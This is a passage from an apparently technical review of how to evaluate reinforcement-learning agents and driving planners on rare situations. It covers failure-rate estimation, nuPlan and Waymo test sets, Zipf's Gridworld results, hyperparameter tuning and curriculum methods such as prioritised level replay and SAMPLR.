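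These savings (14-fold and 34-fold) are far smaller than those for failure search, because estimating a rate requires sampling every kind of failure in known proportions. If the predictor gives a dangerous condition a very low risk, the test will seldom include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as ordinary sampling alone.

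### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem. A model may behave well in a test of a thousand queries but fail when it answers millions, because small risks add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the probability of at least one bad answer is 63%.

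Their method first estimates, for each test query, the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a query that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, although a single attempt at either would probably look safe. The method converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

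In one experiment on queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried for this kind of forecast, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The models date from 2024, and the deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test.

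The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can account for more queries but not for different kinds of queries. An evaluator could apply it to an agent by estimating each task's failure probability from repeated episodes and extrapolating from the highest ones, but this would work only if the sampled tasks resembled the ones left out. A thousand training-distribution episodes in the Gridworld provide little information about the rarest maps, and fitting a line to them would not add any.

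Jones and colleagues also compare forecasting with optimised searches for failures. A search can find a failure too unusual to come up in practice, or miss common failures because it covers the wrong cases, so you can't estimate how often failures will occur by counting the ones it finds.

### Test sets for autonomous driving

Self-driving researchers face all these problems because dangerous situations are rare on the road. Much of their work uses nuPlan, which combines recordings of human driving with a simulator where a planner (a program that chooses the car's path) can take control of the car. The common test sets differ in how they select scenarios.

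| Test set | Size | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Val14 | 1,118 scenarios | up to 100 of each of 14 types |
| Test14-random | 261 scenarios | random selection from the 14 types |
| Test14-hard | 280 scenarios | situations that rule-based planners handle badly |
| interPlan | 80 scenarios | ten of each of eight constructed types |
| Waymo's long-tail test set | 1,505 segments | rare events found in driving logs |

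Val14 is nearly balanced by scenario type, so its average score does not estimate performance in ordinary driving. The balance is not exact, with 100 low-speed scenarios but only 14 of driving behind a long vehicle, according to the counts in *Sequence of Expert* (2025). Weighting the 14 types equally instead of pooling the scenarios could change a score by up to 15 points, based on the total variation distance between the two weightings. *Sequence of Expert* also warns that Test14-random has a very different distribution from Val14. Training sets can be artificial mixtures too. *CarPlanner* (2025) used 176,218 training scenarios, taking 4,000 per type.

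Reporting results by scenario type would let an evaluator weight them later by how often each type occurs in real driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, reports results this way. It also calls for finer scenario-based measures, because the benchmark's overall scores reward cautious driving.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan by adding obstacles, accidents, jaywalkers and lane changes to nuPlan recordings. They tested planners on it without further training and compared the results with the planners' Val14 scores, all out of 100.

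| Planner | Kind | Val14 | interPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | rule-based | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 4 |

The drops are much too large to be chance, because 80 independent scenarios give a standard error below six points even if results vary as much as possible. But with only ten scenarios of each type, the standard error for a single type could reach 16 points.

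Rule-based planners follow rules written by people, so rarity in training cannot explain why their scores fall. PDM-Closed follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attribute its low scores on Test14-hard and interPlan more to such design limits than to the complexity of the scenarios. They added lane changes and continual replanning to a rule-based planner and report the best results of any rule-based planner on both sets. For learned planners, the interPlan scenarios may be rare in training or absent from it. interPlan also uses different scoring, which gives zero to a car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle and rewards completed lane changes.

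*AGENTS-LLM* (2025) calls Val14 saturated, with a version of PDM-Closed scoring 90.8, and says interPlan leaves more room for improvement. *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that some of nuPlan's validation scenes also appear in its training set, which is another weakness of Val14 for testing learned planners. Papers also use different versions of interPlan. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a full version with 335 scenarios, while *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds its own InterPlan-LongTail with 80.

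In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe 4,021 20-second segments of rare events from real driving by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Of these, 1,505 are for testing. To check how rare such events are, they applied their automatic search to 6,391,012 miles of logs. It selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. If the share of segments matches the share of miles, an ordinary sample of 1,505 segments would contain about 0.5 rare segments on average. Finding 1,505 rare ones by random sampling would require checking about 4.7 million segments, or 26,000 hours of driving.

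### Converting a searched-for failure rate

Suppose a search concentrates on a set of situations A that has probability P(A) in normal use. The failure rate in normal use is then

f = P(A) · f(A) + (1 − P(A)) · f(rest)

To use this formula, an evaluator must know P(A) and have an estimate of f(rest). The tested situations must also represent A in the right proportions, or the evaluator must know the sampling probabilities and correct for them. A search that keeps only the failures it finds doesn't meet these requirements, but Uesato and colleagues' risk estimator does, because it samples from a known distribution and can reach every starting condition.

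The conversion is easy in *PC-Diffuser* (2026), which collects all 68 Val14 scenarios where a planner called Diffusion Planner collided, about 7% of the set by the paper's count. Diffusion Planner's collision rate is 100% in these scenarios and zero in the others, so its rate over Val14 is about 7%. That isn't its rate in ordinary driving, because Val14 doesn't follow ordinary driving frequencies. The conversion wouldn't work for another planner tested only on the 68, since it might collide in other scenarios. Comparing the two planners on the 68 would also be unfair to Diffusion Planner, because the scenarios were chosen for its collisions. *PC-Diffuser* therefore also needs its tests on all of Val14.

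Some of the failures may come from the simulation rather than the agent. Hallgarten and colleagues searched Val14 for scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60% and found 51, or 4.6% of the set. In 20 of them, the simulation had an error, such as starting the car off the road. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Removing these 28 cases lowers the rate to 2.1%.

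For Waymo's data, P(A) is about 0.03%, but that is the share of one set of logs that the search selected. It isn't broken down by kind of event, and the search may have missed rare events that its criteria don't cover. Xu and colleagues also score planned paths from 4 to 10 by how closely they match paths rated by people, which is not a failure rate.

If a driver failed in 10% of Waymo's rare segments, those failures would add about 0.003 percentage points to its overall failure rate. If it also completed 10,000 ordinary segments without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those segments would be 0.03%, about nine times as large as the contribution from the rare ones. Testing more rare segments would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in its overall failure rate.

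## Comparing and tuning agents when the ranking depends on the sampling

Evaluators often run these tests to choose between agents, and the sampling can decide which agent looks best. If agents A and B succeed on task i at rates aᵢ and bᵢ, the difference between their scores is

difference = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

If agent A is at least as good as agent B on every task, A leads or ties under any task weights. If each agent is better on at least one task, A leads under some weights and B leads under others.

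### Rank changes in Zipf's Gridworld

Chan and colleagues tested several agent designs in the Gridworld. Their standard IMPALA agent has an LSTM memory, a network that carries information from one step to the next. They replaced it with a transformer in one variant and, in another, with an MLP, a plain network that keeps nothing from earlier steps. They also tried adding self-supervised losses, which train the network on its observations without using reward. One trains it to reconstruct the image it receives. Another, adapted from a method called BYOL, trains it to predict learned representations instead of the image.

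| Agent | Training distribution | Uniform | Rare-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPALA, LSTM | 85% | 69% | 24% |
| IMPALA, LSTM and visual reconstruction | 99% | 80% | 29% |
| IMPALA, LSTM and BYOL | 75% | 31% | 3% |
| IMPALA, MLP | not given | 77% | 13% |
| IMPALA, transformer | not given | 82% | 22% |
| R2D2 | 67% | 35% | 18% |

The transformer has the highest uniform score, but visual reconstruction has the highest rare-only score. The MLP beats the LSTM by 8 points on the uniform test and loses to it by 11 on the rare-only test. BYOL leads R2D2 by 8 points on the training distribution, but trails it by 4 under uniform sampling and by 15 on the rare combinations.

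An evaluator can calculate how much weight the rare tasks need before a ranking reverses. If agent A leads agent B by d on the other tasks and B leads A by e on the rare ones, they tie when the rare tasks carry d/(d + e) of the weight. A uniform test gives the rare combinations 4% of the weight. The MLP leads the LSTM by about 8.8 points on the 384 combinations outside the rare group, so the LSTM moves ahead only if the rare combinations carry more than 44% of the weight. The ranking of the transformer and visual reconstruction reverses at 25%.

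The agents' ranking on rare tasks is less certain than their ranking on the uniform test. Each of the 16 rare combinations is worth 6.25 points, so the MLP's 11-point deficit is equivalent to fewer than two combinations, and the transformer's 7-point deficit to about one. The MLP's 8-point lead on the uniform test is equivalent to 32 combinations. Chan and colleagues' warning against reading much into differences between their agents therefore applies most to the rare-only column.

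### Equal training scores in the other environments

In the Playroom's lifting task, seven designs scored 99.9% or 100% on the training distribution but between 46% and 66% on the uniform test. R2D2 had the highest training score, at 100%, but scored 57% on the uniform test. In Zipf's Labyrinth, R2D2 and the IMPALA agent with a transformer tied at 0.46 of human performance on the forward training mixture, but on the rare tasks R2D2 scored 0.30 and the transformer agent scored 0.05.

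The training score can also be higher for the weaker agent. In the putting task, plain IMPALA had the best training score, at 98.7%. An IMPALA agent that also reconstructed the image and the instruction scored 97.6% in training but beat plain IMPALA on both other tests, by 68% to 62% on the uniform test and 58% to 49% on rare objects.

Whether such a loss helps with rare tasks in particular can depend on how the gain is expressed. Chan and colleagues report that visual reconstruction improved Gridworld performance by a relative 20% on the rarest combinations and 16% on the uniform test. In percentage points, the uniform score rose more (11 against 5), and failures fell by about 35% on the uniform test but only 7% on the rare one. The benefit for rare tasks is clearer in the lifting result, where reconstructing both image and instruction raised the score on rare objects by 7 points while the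 uniform score fell by 1.

In the putting task, R2D2 scored slightly below IMPALA on both the uniform and rare-only tests, even with prioritised replay, which replays surprising experiences more often. Chan and colleagues strengthened the prioritisation to cope with the heavier skew, but this made little difference. On the lifting task, a third algorithm, V-MPO, scored 97% in training and 39% on the uniform test, though the researchers caution that they may not have found good settings for it.

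### An episodic-memory agent and a test with four tasks

*Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* describes an agent designed for this problem. The agent adds a store of past situations to IMPALA, each saved with the network's internal state at the time. In a new situation, it retrieves the closest matches and feeds their saved states into the network. To find rare situations, the method trains the network to match each image with an altered copy of itself (contrastive learning), and a separate buffer tracks which images keep producing large errors. The buffer treats these situations as likely rare and passes them to the store.

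The results below come from a Gridworld with ten maps and ten objects.

| Agent | Training distribution | Uniform | Rare-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPALA | 88.3% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| With visual reconstruction | 90.2% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| With episodic memory | 92.9% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| With memory and contrastive learning | 94.8% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Full agent, which also selects rare situations | 98.5% | 66.3% | 25.2% |

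The full agent comes first on all three tests, but on the rare-only test it leads by a tenth of a point. That test contains only four combinations, two objects on each of two maps. The layouts and starting positions are fixed, so an agent tends to solve a combination either almost every time or almost never, and the scores cluster near multiples of 25. All three agents with a memory apparently solved one combination out of four. Selecting rare situations raised the uniform score by 14 points, but this test gives no evidence that it helped with the rarest combinations.

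The selection step raised the rare-only score from 43.0% to 55.6% in a three-dimensional environment that the researchers built. But that environment has only seven maps and five objects, so the rarest 20% of each amounts to one object on one or two maps. The researchers also cut the Labyrinth from 30 tasks to six, which leaves one or two rare tasks.

The researchers argue that the smaller Gridworld may be no easier than the original, because they could run only 50 parallel copies of the agent and 40 million steps of training. Even so, they did not reproduce the original results. Their IMPALA scored much lower on the uniform and rare-only tests than Chan and colleagues' did, and an improvement on a weak baseline may not carry over to a stronger one.

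### How much one agent's score depends on its settings

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the size of a memory. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* reports results for 14 combinations of four hyperparameters that control the memory. The training score stayed between 97.3% and 99.9%, while the uniform score ranged from 67.6% to 84.4% and the rare-only score from 0% to 74.8%.

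The combination with the highest training score also had the highest uniform score, but it scored 49.9% on the rare-only test. The combination that scored 74.8% on rare tasks had a training score of 99.1%, the same as three others that scored about 25% on rare tasks. The combination with the second-highest training score, 99.4%, failed every rare task.

These results have no error bars, and chance alone could produce most of the spread in the rare-only scores. Suppose each of the 14 versions had an independent 25% chance of learning each of the four rare combinations. On average, 4.4 versions would learn none, 5.9 would learn one, 3.0 would learn two and 0.7 would learn three or more. The actual counts were five, six, two and one. About half the time, at least one of these equally good versions would score 75% or higher.

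The best combination scored 84.4% on the uniform test, 18 points above the full agent in the main comparison. The difference may be due to the number of situations moved into memory at each transfer, which was 512 for the main agent, according to the paper's list of settings, and between 8 and 128 for the combinations in this experiment. Changing the settings affected this agent's score by more than the 14-point gap between it and the next best design, so a ranking of designs could easily reflect how well the researchers tuned each one. The paper doesn't report which score they used to choose their final settings.

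### What a nearly saturated training score can detect

In the lifting task, failing on all ten of the rarest objects lowers an agent's score on the training distribution by only about a twentieth of a point. Suppose two agents fail in 0.1% of other episodes, and only one of them also fails on those objects. By Miller's formula, an evaluator would need about 65,000 training-distribution episodes from each agent to tell them apart. Even then, the gap between their scores could be smaller than the differences between training runs. A few dozen episodes with rare targets would reveal the weaker agent.

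*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for choosing when to stop training a classifier, using six image, text and medical datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy on validation data (data kept aside for such choices) left accuracy on the worst group of examples an average of 15.0 points below that of the best available stopping point. The average shortfall was 2.7 points when training stopped at the highest balanced accuracy, and 1.8 when it stopped where the worst class did best. For overall accuracy, the shortfall ranged from 1.9 points on one dataset to 30.9 on another.

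The selection rule can also change the ranking of methods. *Just Train Twice* (2021) compares training methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which some birds appear against an unusual background. Two of the methods aim to protect the worst group: Learning from Failure, and CVaR DRO, which concentrates training on the examples with the largest errors. When tuned for average validation accuracy, Learning from Failure scored 44.1% on the worst group and CVaR DRO scored 62.0%. When tuned for worst-group accuracy, Learning from Failure rose to 78.0% and CVaR DRO to 75.9%.

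These figures come from classifiers and may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In both fields, though, a developer who judges by an average dominated by frequent cases has little reason to choose the stopping point or settings that help rare ones.

### Skewed training scores or a balanced validation set

Tuning only on the skewed training score, as Chan and colleagues did, suits a developer who doesn't know how use will differ from training. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) follows the same rule, on the grounds that practitioners have only training-distribution data before deployment. Chan and colleagues' tuning still relied partly on uniform sampling, because they started each search from settings that had worked well with it in similar environments.

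The rule is little help in choosing among settings once training scores approach 100%. Chan and colleagues stopped tuning once they found settings with strong training performance. Other settings with equally strong training scores might have done much better or worse on rare tasks. In Gridworld, the LSTM scored 69% and the transformer 82%, a smaller gap than the one between the best and worst settings of the episodic-memory agent.

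A separate balanced validation set avoids this problem, as long as it isn't the final test. If a developer tries many settings on the uniform or rare-only test and reports the best result, luck will inflate the score, as in the example of the 14 identical agents. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a related risk within training, where an algorithm that repeatedly looks for the worst group in one fixed sample can overfit to that sample. Its method reduces the risk by adding random noise to each comparison.

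A separate validation set in the Gridworld needs new maps, because new episodes alone would repeat the fixed maps of the test. A developer could generate another 20 maps with the same skew, train agents on those, and choose the settings that give the best uniform score there. The final agents would then train on the original maps with those settings. In the Playroom, a second set of 50 objects would serve the same purpose.

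A balanced validation set still gives the developer information about the kind of test to expect. Koh and colleagues point out that tuning on data from different domains makes mild implicit use of domain labels, even if the training method ignores them. The comparison remains fair if every agent gets the same validation tasks and the developer discloses them. If validation data can come only from the training distribution, importance weighting can correct the average, but in the Gridworld the corrected average would be very imprecise.

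### A tuning procedure

A developer can combine these precautions as follows:

1. Choose the score to select on, and a rule for ties, before training any candidates.
2. Create validation tasks with the same skew in training as the test tasks, but no tasks in common with them.
3. Try the same number of settings for each design, with several training runs for each setting.
4. Fix the chosen settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training).
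5. Train new agents from fresh seeds, run every test once and report all the scores.

The score in the first step should match the claim the developer wants to make. For a claim about both common and rare tasks, the developer could select agents by their uniform score and require a minimum score on the rare tasks. The score on the single worst task is a noisy target for tuning. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups of images, tuning on the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than tuning on the single worst group.

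*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on at least five seeds, testing on different seeds, and giving every method the same tuning budget. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments and found that conclusions varied more when researchers used only three seeds to choose settings. Tuning on a subset of the environments also made conclusions less stable. With four of the six environments, stable conclusions still required many seeds, which cancelled out the reduction in computation.

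Developers need a rule for choosing a checkpoint because the best time to stop training for common tasks may not be the best for rare ones. A developer who saves 100 checkpoints and reports the one with the highest rare-only score is again using test scores to make the choice. Chan and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median score over a fixed stretch of late training. A developer who wants to select a checkpoint by its score on rare tasks has to split those tasks between validation and testing, which would leave only eight of the Gridworld's 16 for each.

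For the final comparison, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends pairing the agents, for example by giving both the same starting conditions, so that some of the chance variation cancels out. It also warns against treating the random seed as a hyperparameter. Training one design with ten seeds and comparing only the best resulting agent would give that design an unfair advantage over one trained once.

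### Telling the agent how often tasks appear

A developer who knows how often each task occurs could give rare tasks more weight in training. Chen and colleagues do this by setting the strength of a correction from the number of demonstrations. Chan and colleagues argue against relying on known frequencies, since it may be hard to infer how real experience is skewed. They do not consider reweighting the Labyrinth's tasks by hand a satisfying solution to the benchmark, and prefer methods that use what the agent can observe, such as how surprising an experience is.

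Their rule makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether an agent can learn from skewed experience without help. It is too strict for judging a product whose developer has reliable counts for every task, because that developer can use them in practice. The counts may still miss the skew that matters, since a dataset can have equal numbers of cups and bowls but hardly any transparent cups.

Reweighting training episodes also differs from changing how often the agent trains on each task. In the Gridworld, weighting episodes to match uniform sampling gives the rarest combination a very large weight, but the agent still encounters it just as rarely. Sampling every combination equally often gives the agent more experience of the rare ones, but the experiment then becomes a balanced control and no longer tests learning from skewed data.

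An agent may have only a rough idea of the skew. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) considers an agent in a version of Zipf's Gridworld that doesn't know the Zipf exponent but expects it to be near 2.5. The agent can choose among policies trained with different exponents. The researchers calculated limits on how well it could do when the true exponent differed from the one it expected, and found a harsher trade-off when it had fewer policies to choose from.

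Some methods need no frequencies during training but still need them for tuning. *Just Train Twice* trains a classifier, then a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It uses no group labels in either round, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when the researchers tuned with group labels and 62.5% when they tuned on average accuracy. With group labels, worst-group accuracy held up with only 119 labelled validation images but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

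*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) removes the need for those labels as well. It groups validation examples by their true class and by the prediction of a deliberately biased classifier, then weights the groups equally. A developer could try something similar with agents by grouping episodes according to what a poorly trained agent does in them, but some groups might reflect difficulty more than rarity.

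An agent that uses known task frequencies and one that has to infer them are solving different problems, even if they train on the same episodes. A comparison should therefore state what each agent's developer knew about the frequencies during training and tuning, and rank the two kinds of agent separately.

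## Evaluating agents whose training levels are generated or selected by a curriculum

In many simulated environments, a program builds each level, such as a maze or racetrack, from a random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices), so there is no fixed list of tasks to weight equally. "Uniform" then usually means that every seed, or every setting of the generator, is equally likely. Some kinds of situation can still come up much more often than others.

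In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, so a maze has about 42 walls on average. At that rate, a maze with 60 or more walls comes up about once in 650 levels, and 1,000 random seeds would produce one or two. If mazes with many walls are the hard ones, a test that samples seeds uniformly hardly covers them. To get 100 mazes with at least 60 walls, an evaluator would need to generate about 65,000 random mazes, or could instead place 60 walls at random in each of 100 mazes.

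The generator also doesn't check that the mouse can reach the cheese. About 7% of levels are unsolvable when the cheese can be anywhere, and about 18% when it is always in the top-left corner, where two walls are enough to seal it off. A perfect agent would therefore score about 93% on one set of levels and 82% on the other. Scores from different generators are comparable only after the evaluator removes the unsolvable levels or reports the highest possible score.

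### Three distributions of levels

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which levels an agent trains on as it learns. With a curriculum, an evaluator has to keep three distributions apart:

- the generator's distribution, g(ℓ), which is the probability that the program produces level ℓ;
- the curriculum's distribution, cₖ(ℓ), which is the probability that the agent trains on level ℓ at training step k;
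- the test distribution, q(ℓ), which the evaluator chooses.

The simplest training method, domain randomisation, draws every level from the generator, so g and cₖ are the same. An adaptive curriculum changes cₖ during training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a loop in which the current curriculum determines the agent's experience, and the agent's behaviour then informs the next curriculum.

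"Training-distribution score" is therefore ambiguous for such an agent. The test levels could come from the generator, from the average of cₖ over training, or from the levels in use at the end of training. The last option is a poor test because the curriculum chose those levels based on this agent's results. A rare-only test is ambiguous too, because mazes that the generator rarely produces may have been common in training. Two agents trained with the same generator and method can also end up with different training distributions. To compare them, an evaluator needs one test distribution that doesn't depend on either agent and a log of the levels each agent trained on.

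### How prioritised level replay selects levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a widely used curriculum that keeps a store of past levels and returns to the ones that seem most useful. In its later form it works as follows:

1. At the start of each round, choose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to replay a stored level or generate a new one.
2. Run the agent on a new level and give the level a score for how much the agent could still learn from it.
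3. Keep the level if its score is high enough, and discard the lowest-scoring one.
4. When replaying, choose a stored level by its score and by how long ago the agent last played it.
5. Train on the episode and update the level's score.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives the probability of replaying level i in a form equivalent to

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σ (c − Cⱼ)

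Here Sᵢ is the level's score, and the function h turns scores into weights. A smaller β concentrates replay on the highest scores. In the second term, c is the number of levels sampled so far and Cᵢ is that number when level i was last sampled, so the term favours levels whose scores are out of date. The setting ρ divides the probability between the two terms.

This rule can itself create a skew. If h is one divided by the level's rank by score, the first term is a Zipfian distribution with exponent 1/β. With 8,000 stored levels, β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the ten highest-scoring levels would get at least 21% of the replays at any moment.

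The score is usually an estimate of regret, which is the best return any agent could get on the level minus the return this agent gets. The return is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose one kind of maze makes up 1% of generated levels, and the agent's regret is 0.5 on that kind and 0.02 on all others. If the curriculum sampled levels in proportion to regret, those mazes would make up 20% of training. Once the agent's regret on them also fell to 0.02, their share would drop back to 1%.

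Selecting levels by regret also keeps a curriculum away from unsolvable levels, since no agent could do better on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead selected levels with the lowest return, around 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most of their cheese-in-the-corner runs, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary mazes.

The original Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) trains on new levels as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that this method has no robustness guarantee and introduces a version that does, often called robust PLR, which trains only on replayed levels and uses new ones only for scoring. The guarantee limits the agent's worst regret over all levels, but it applies at a theoretical equilibrium that training may not reach.

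### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

Selecting difficult levels is harmless if the agent can see everything that matters. A mouse that can see the whole maze doesn't need to know how common such mazes are. Selection can cause problems when something hidden affects which action is best, because the agent then has to act on the odds it learned in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

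One test game ends with a choice between an apple and a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level shows which. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct with probability q, always choosing it earns 3q on average and always choosing the banana earns 10(1 − q), so the apple is better only when q is above 10/13, or about 77%. In the main experiment the true value of q was 70%, so the banana averages 3.0 points and the apple 2.1. A curriculum that raised q to 80% during training would teach the agent to choose the apple, which earns 30% less than the banana at the true value.

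The same game shows that uniform tests can reward the wrong behaviour when agents have to act on odds they can't see. If the apple really were correct 80% of the time, choosing it would be right, because it would average 2.4 points and the banana 2.0. But on a test with equal numbers of apple and banana levels, an agent that always chose the apple would average 1.5 points, and one that always chose the banana would average 5.0.

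In Jiang and colleagues' runs, robust PLR did worst. The correct fruit kept switching in its curriculum because the levels with the highest regret were those where the agent's current choice was wrong. Domain randomisation used the right odds, but its agent reached only about 1.0 point because it struggled with the rooms that come before the choice. The remedy, which the researchers call naive grounding, was to draw the correct fruit from the true distribution every time and let the curriculum control only the rooms.

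Naive grounding has a cost when the hidden condition affects the whole episode. A self-driving car needs practice on ice, but at true frequencies it would seldom get any. SAMPLR, the researchers' second method, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks and corrects the consequences that the agent learns from. At each step it:

1. calculates how likely each ice rate is, given the true distribution and what has happened so far in the episode;
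2. draws an ice rate from those probabilities and applies it to a second simulator, set to the same physical state as the first;
3. carries out the agent's action in the second simulator and trains on the result.

By Bayes' rule, P(θ | history) is proportional to P(θ) · P(history | θ), where θ is the hidden condition and P(θ) is its true probability. The agent encounters icy situations more often than it would in real use, but its expectations about what comes next match the true probabilities.

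One experiment used racing tracks with invisible ice. The share of icy track followed a distribution with a mean of about 6%. The agents were then tested on longer, more complex Formula 1 tracks, with ten training runs per method.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
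| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, naive grounding and SAMPLR score about the same, with standard errors of 6 points each. At 40% ice, SAMPLR leads by 120 points. By calculation, fewer than one track in 2,000 has that much ice under the true distribution, so a 120-point gain on those tracks would raise the overall average by less than a tenth of a point. Detecting the benefit requires a test that deliberately samples icy tracks.

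In the experiment, robust PLR gave its agent less ice than domain randomisation did. This is the opposite of the bias in the researchers' introductory example, where too much ice makes a driver overcautious. The researchers suggest that ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore allow higher regret. On the true distribution, robust PLR scored 38 points below domain randomisation, which could be chance, but it scored 75 points below naive grounding, a gap of more than three standard errors.

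SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden condition and a simulator that can restart from any state. In this experiment the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a learned, imperfect model.

### Scoring agents on their worst levels

Researchers have often tested such agents on a few mazes designed by hand. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that hand-designed mazes are arbitrary and don't test the central claim for these curricula, which is that agents become robust in the worst solvable cases. Their alternative has four steps:

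1. Generate random levels, discarding any that are unsolvable, until there are 10,000 solvable ones.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Find the worst fraction of levels, for example the 100 with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report the average success rate from the new episodes.

The result is an estimate of conditional value at risk over levels. Without the solvability check, the score on the worst fraction would be of little use because if, for example, 7% of levels were unsolvable, every agent would score zero on its worst 5%.

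The second run removes the effect of bad luck in choosing the levels. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level, the 100 levels with the worst results out of 10,000 would average about 58% in the first run and 90% in the second. When levels differ in difficulty, the second average can still be higher than the agent's true success rate on the 100 hardest levels, because some of those levels will have been left out after the agent got lucky on them in the first run.

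Rutherford and colleagues used the procedure to compare their own curriculum method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, a version of PLR that also makes small random edits to stored levels. SFL scores each level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time, and zero for levels it always or never solves.

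In a simulated task where one robot steers around obstacles, all the methods had similar average success over the full set of sampled levels, but SFL did better on the worst x% of levels for a wide range of x. In Minigrid, a maze where the agent sees only a small area ahead, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed mazes, while SFL was clearly ahead on the worst sampled ones. Both comparisons used ten training runs per method. SFL's lead in Minigrid depends partly on the maximum number of walls the generator can place. With that maximum halved, the methods performed very similarly, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better on the very worst levels.

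Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents with equal scores may fail on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also counted, for each pair of methods, how many levels one solved more often than the other.

Hand-designed levels are still useful when an agent is also tested on random samples. Even the worst 1% of generated mazes include only layouts that the generator can produce. A layout that comes up once in 100,000 levels has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000, but a person can draw it directly. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* reports results on both human-designed and randomly generated levels, which covers more than either would alone.

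*No Regrets* also examined which levels the curricula stored. The table shows averages over training for two of the regret-based methods and for SFL.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored by PLR | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| All levels sampled by SFL | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

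PLR and ACCEL are meant to find levels where the agent could do much better, but the agent already solved most of the levels they stored. Rutherford and colleagues blame their regret estimates, which rely on the agent's own predictions of its future reward. Those predictions are poor when the agent can see little of its surroundings. A curriculum using nearly exact regret on solvable levels did about as well as SFL in the robot task, which supports this explanation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a regret-based curriculum gave an agent much practice on hard levels.

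Work from 2026 mostly agrees that regret estimates are flawed. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose a better one, although three of the four researchers had worked on *No Regrets*. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse.

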